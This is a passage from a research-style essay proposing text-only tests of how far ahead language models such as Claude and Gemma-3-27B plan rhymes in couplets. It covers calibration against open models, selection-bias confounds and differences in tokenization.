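is the share of the planning effect that $k$ words of preparation can produce. The smallest $k$ for which $f_k$ reaches, say, 0.9 is the model's lead in words. If the scores were 12% for $k=1$, 30% for $k=3$ and 32% normally, the lead would be three words. Using $S_1$ as the baseline also corrects for an improviser's freedom to stop wherever a rhyme fits, which the usual chance level doesn't. If $S_{\text{full}}$ is no higher than $S_1$, there is no measurable planning and the lead is undefined.

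Nobody outside Anthropic can change Claude's attention mask, but a researcher can approximate the change with prefill. The researcher collects second lines that Claude wrote after other first lines about the same scene, removes the last $k$ words, places each remaining opening after the first line being tested, and has Claude finish it. Claude may have written these openings to set up other rhymes, so they should come from first lines that end in many different sounds. The researcher can check whether the approximation is good enough by making Gemma-3-27B's improviser both ways and comparing the scores.

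### Running the same tests on every model

The obvious models to start with are Gemma-3-27B, which uses the newline to rhyme, and Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which use the last word of the first line. Each would complete the same forced openings as Claude, write lines to match the same changed rhymes, and regenerate the last words of its own lines.

Three models are too few to validate a test of where the plan is. A test that ranked them at random would put Gemma-3-27B first one time in three. We could add Gemma2 9B, which also responds to steering at the newline, and Gemma-3-12B, which doesn't use its newline. The chance of a perfect ranking by luck would then fall to one in ten. Gemma-3-12B is especially useful because it belongs to the same family as the 27B model. Comparisons within a single model are the most informative, though, because training and vocabulary stay the same.

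A good text-only test should give these results in Gemma-3-27B:

| Condition | Rhyming | Regeneration test | Prefill and changed-rhyme tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | High | Highest | Earlier words depend on the rhyme |
| Second line can't read the newline | High | Slightly lower | Still depend on the rhyme |
| Second line can't read the last word | High | Slightly lower | Still depend on the rhyme |
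| Second line can't read either | Near chance | Near chance | Little dependence after the first word |
| Rhyme hidden until the last word | Fairly high | Close to chance | No dependence on the rhyme |

The last row is the most important, because it separates planning from rhyming. It also measures a confound in the prefill test. If two first lines still lead to different next words when each line's last word is hidden from the model, the difference must come from the rest of the lines' wording.

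The researcher should settle the scoring rules on the open models before collecting any output from Claude, because the choice of rule can change the result. When Jacopin injected features at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, the number of lines with the target rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. Once he excluded lines that ended on the injected word itself, the number rose only from 17 to 23, which chance could easily explain.

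### Matching models that rhyme equally well

The measures Maar and colleagues used all rise with how often a model rhymes, so a text-only test might just rank the models by rhyming ability.

Keeping only the couplets that rhyme can make an improviser look like a planner. Suppose 20% of an improviser's openings happen to suit the required rhyme. With the first line hidden, the model completes half of those openings with a word from the right rhyme family, and none of the others. Across all its openings, its regeneration rate is 10%, the same as chance.

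Now suppose that with the first line visible, the model always rhymes after a suitable opening and rhymes a quarter of the time after any other. It rhymes in 40% of couplets, and half of those rhyming couplets have suitable openings. If the researcher keeps only the rhyming couplets, the regeneration rate rises to 25%, while the chance level stays at about 10%. The rate rises because the selection removed most of the openings that didn't suit the rhyme, even though the model hasn't planned anything.

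A better method is to use a pilot sample to choose first lines for which every model rhymes at least 90% of the time, then test the models on those lines with fresh samples and keep every couplet. This will exclude many lines, since even Qwen-3 14B often misses an exact rhyme. The remaining lines will be the easy ones, which may need less planning, so the test could underestimate how much a model plans on harder rhymes.

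### What the possible results would mean

If the tests don't distinguish Gemma-3-27B from its own improviser, neither a high nor a low score from Claude would be evidence about planning, and the researcher should improve the tests before spending more on Claude.

The tests will most likely detect the improviser but fail to distinguish models that use the newline from models that read the last word. Claude's lead would then be evidence about how far ahead it prepares for the rhyme, but not about whether it uses the newline.

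Another possibility is that the two newline models score higher than the rest. This wouldn't show that a high-scoring Claude uses its newline too, because the Gemma models might score higher for another reason, such as their training data. The researcher can check by blocking the newline in Gemma-3-27B. If its score stays well above those of the last-word models, the newline doesn't explain the high score. The score seems more likely to stay high than to fall, because Maar and colleagues found only a limited loss in regeneration when they blocked one position.

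Claude might also score higher than every open model. This would fit Anthropic's account, in which Claude plans particular words, but the calibration would be little help in interpreting the score because nobody has shown strong word planning in an open model. To extend the scale, researchers could name a last word in the prompt, have each open model write towards it, and then remove the instruction before running the regeneration test. If Claude's ordinary couplets scored as high as these prompted ones, their openings would suit the rhyme as well as openings written by a model that was given its last word in advance.

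A score near the improviser's would be the most surprising. If the tests had worked on all the open models, it would be evidence that Haiku 4.5 does little backward planning in ordinary couplets. It wouldn't directly contradict the 2025 result, because that was for a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Differences between the open models and Claude

Models split words into tokens differently. Maar and colleagues counted how many of the rhyme words in their data were single tokens:

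| Model family | Vocabulary size | Rhyme words that are single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 51% |
| Qwen 3 | 152,000 | 51% |

A lead measured in tokens would therefore mean different things in different model families. Measuring it in words avoids most of this problem. Maar and colleagues also checked whether some models start with token representations that group rhyming words together. The similarities were comparable across most models, so this probably doesn't explain why some rhyme better.

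The prompt format may matter more. Maar and colleagues put the plain heading "A rhyming couplet:" before each first line, while Claude receives its text as a conversation. Formatting can have a large effect on rhyming. The base models that Jacopin used never rhymed on bare prompts, but rhymed 78% of the time after he primed them with rhyming examples. The researcher should test the open models in a chat format, with the first line in the model's own reply, and repeat the patching in that format, because Gemma-3-27B might not use its newline the same way there.

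Claude's size and training are harder to account for because Anthropic hasn't disclosed them. Size doesn't predict which open models use the newline, and nobody has identified the property that does, so the researcher can't choose an open model that shares it with Claude.

Some evidence suggests that findings can carry over between models. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the circuit for multi-step factual questions in Gemma-2-2B looks similar to the one in Claude, a much larger model. But answering those questions is a different task from rhyming, and they also found that Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms for different kinds of planning. For rhymes, the open models differ in which token they read, so a similar score from Claude wouldn't show that it shares a mechanism with any of them.
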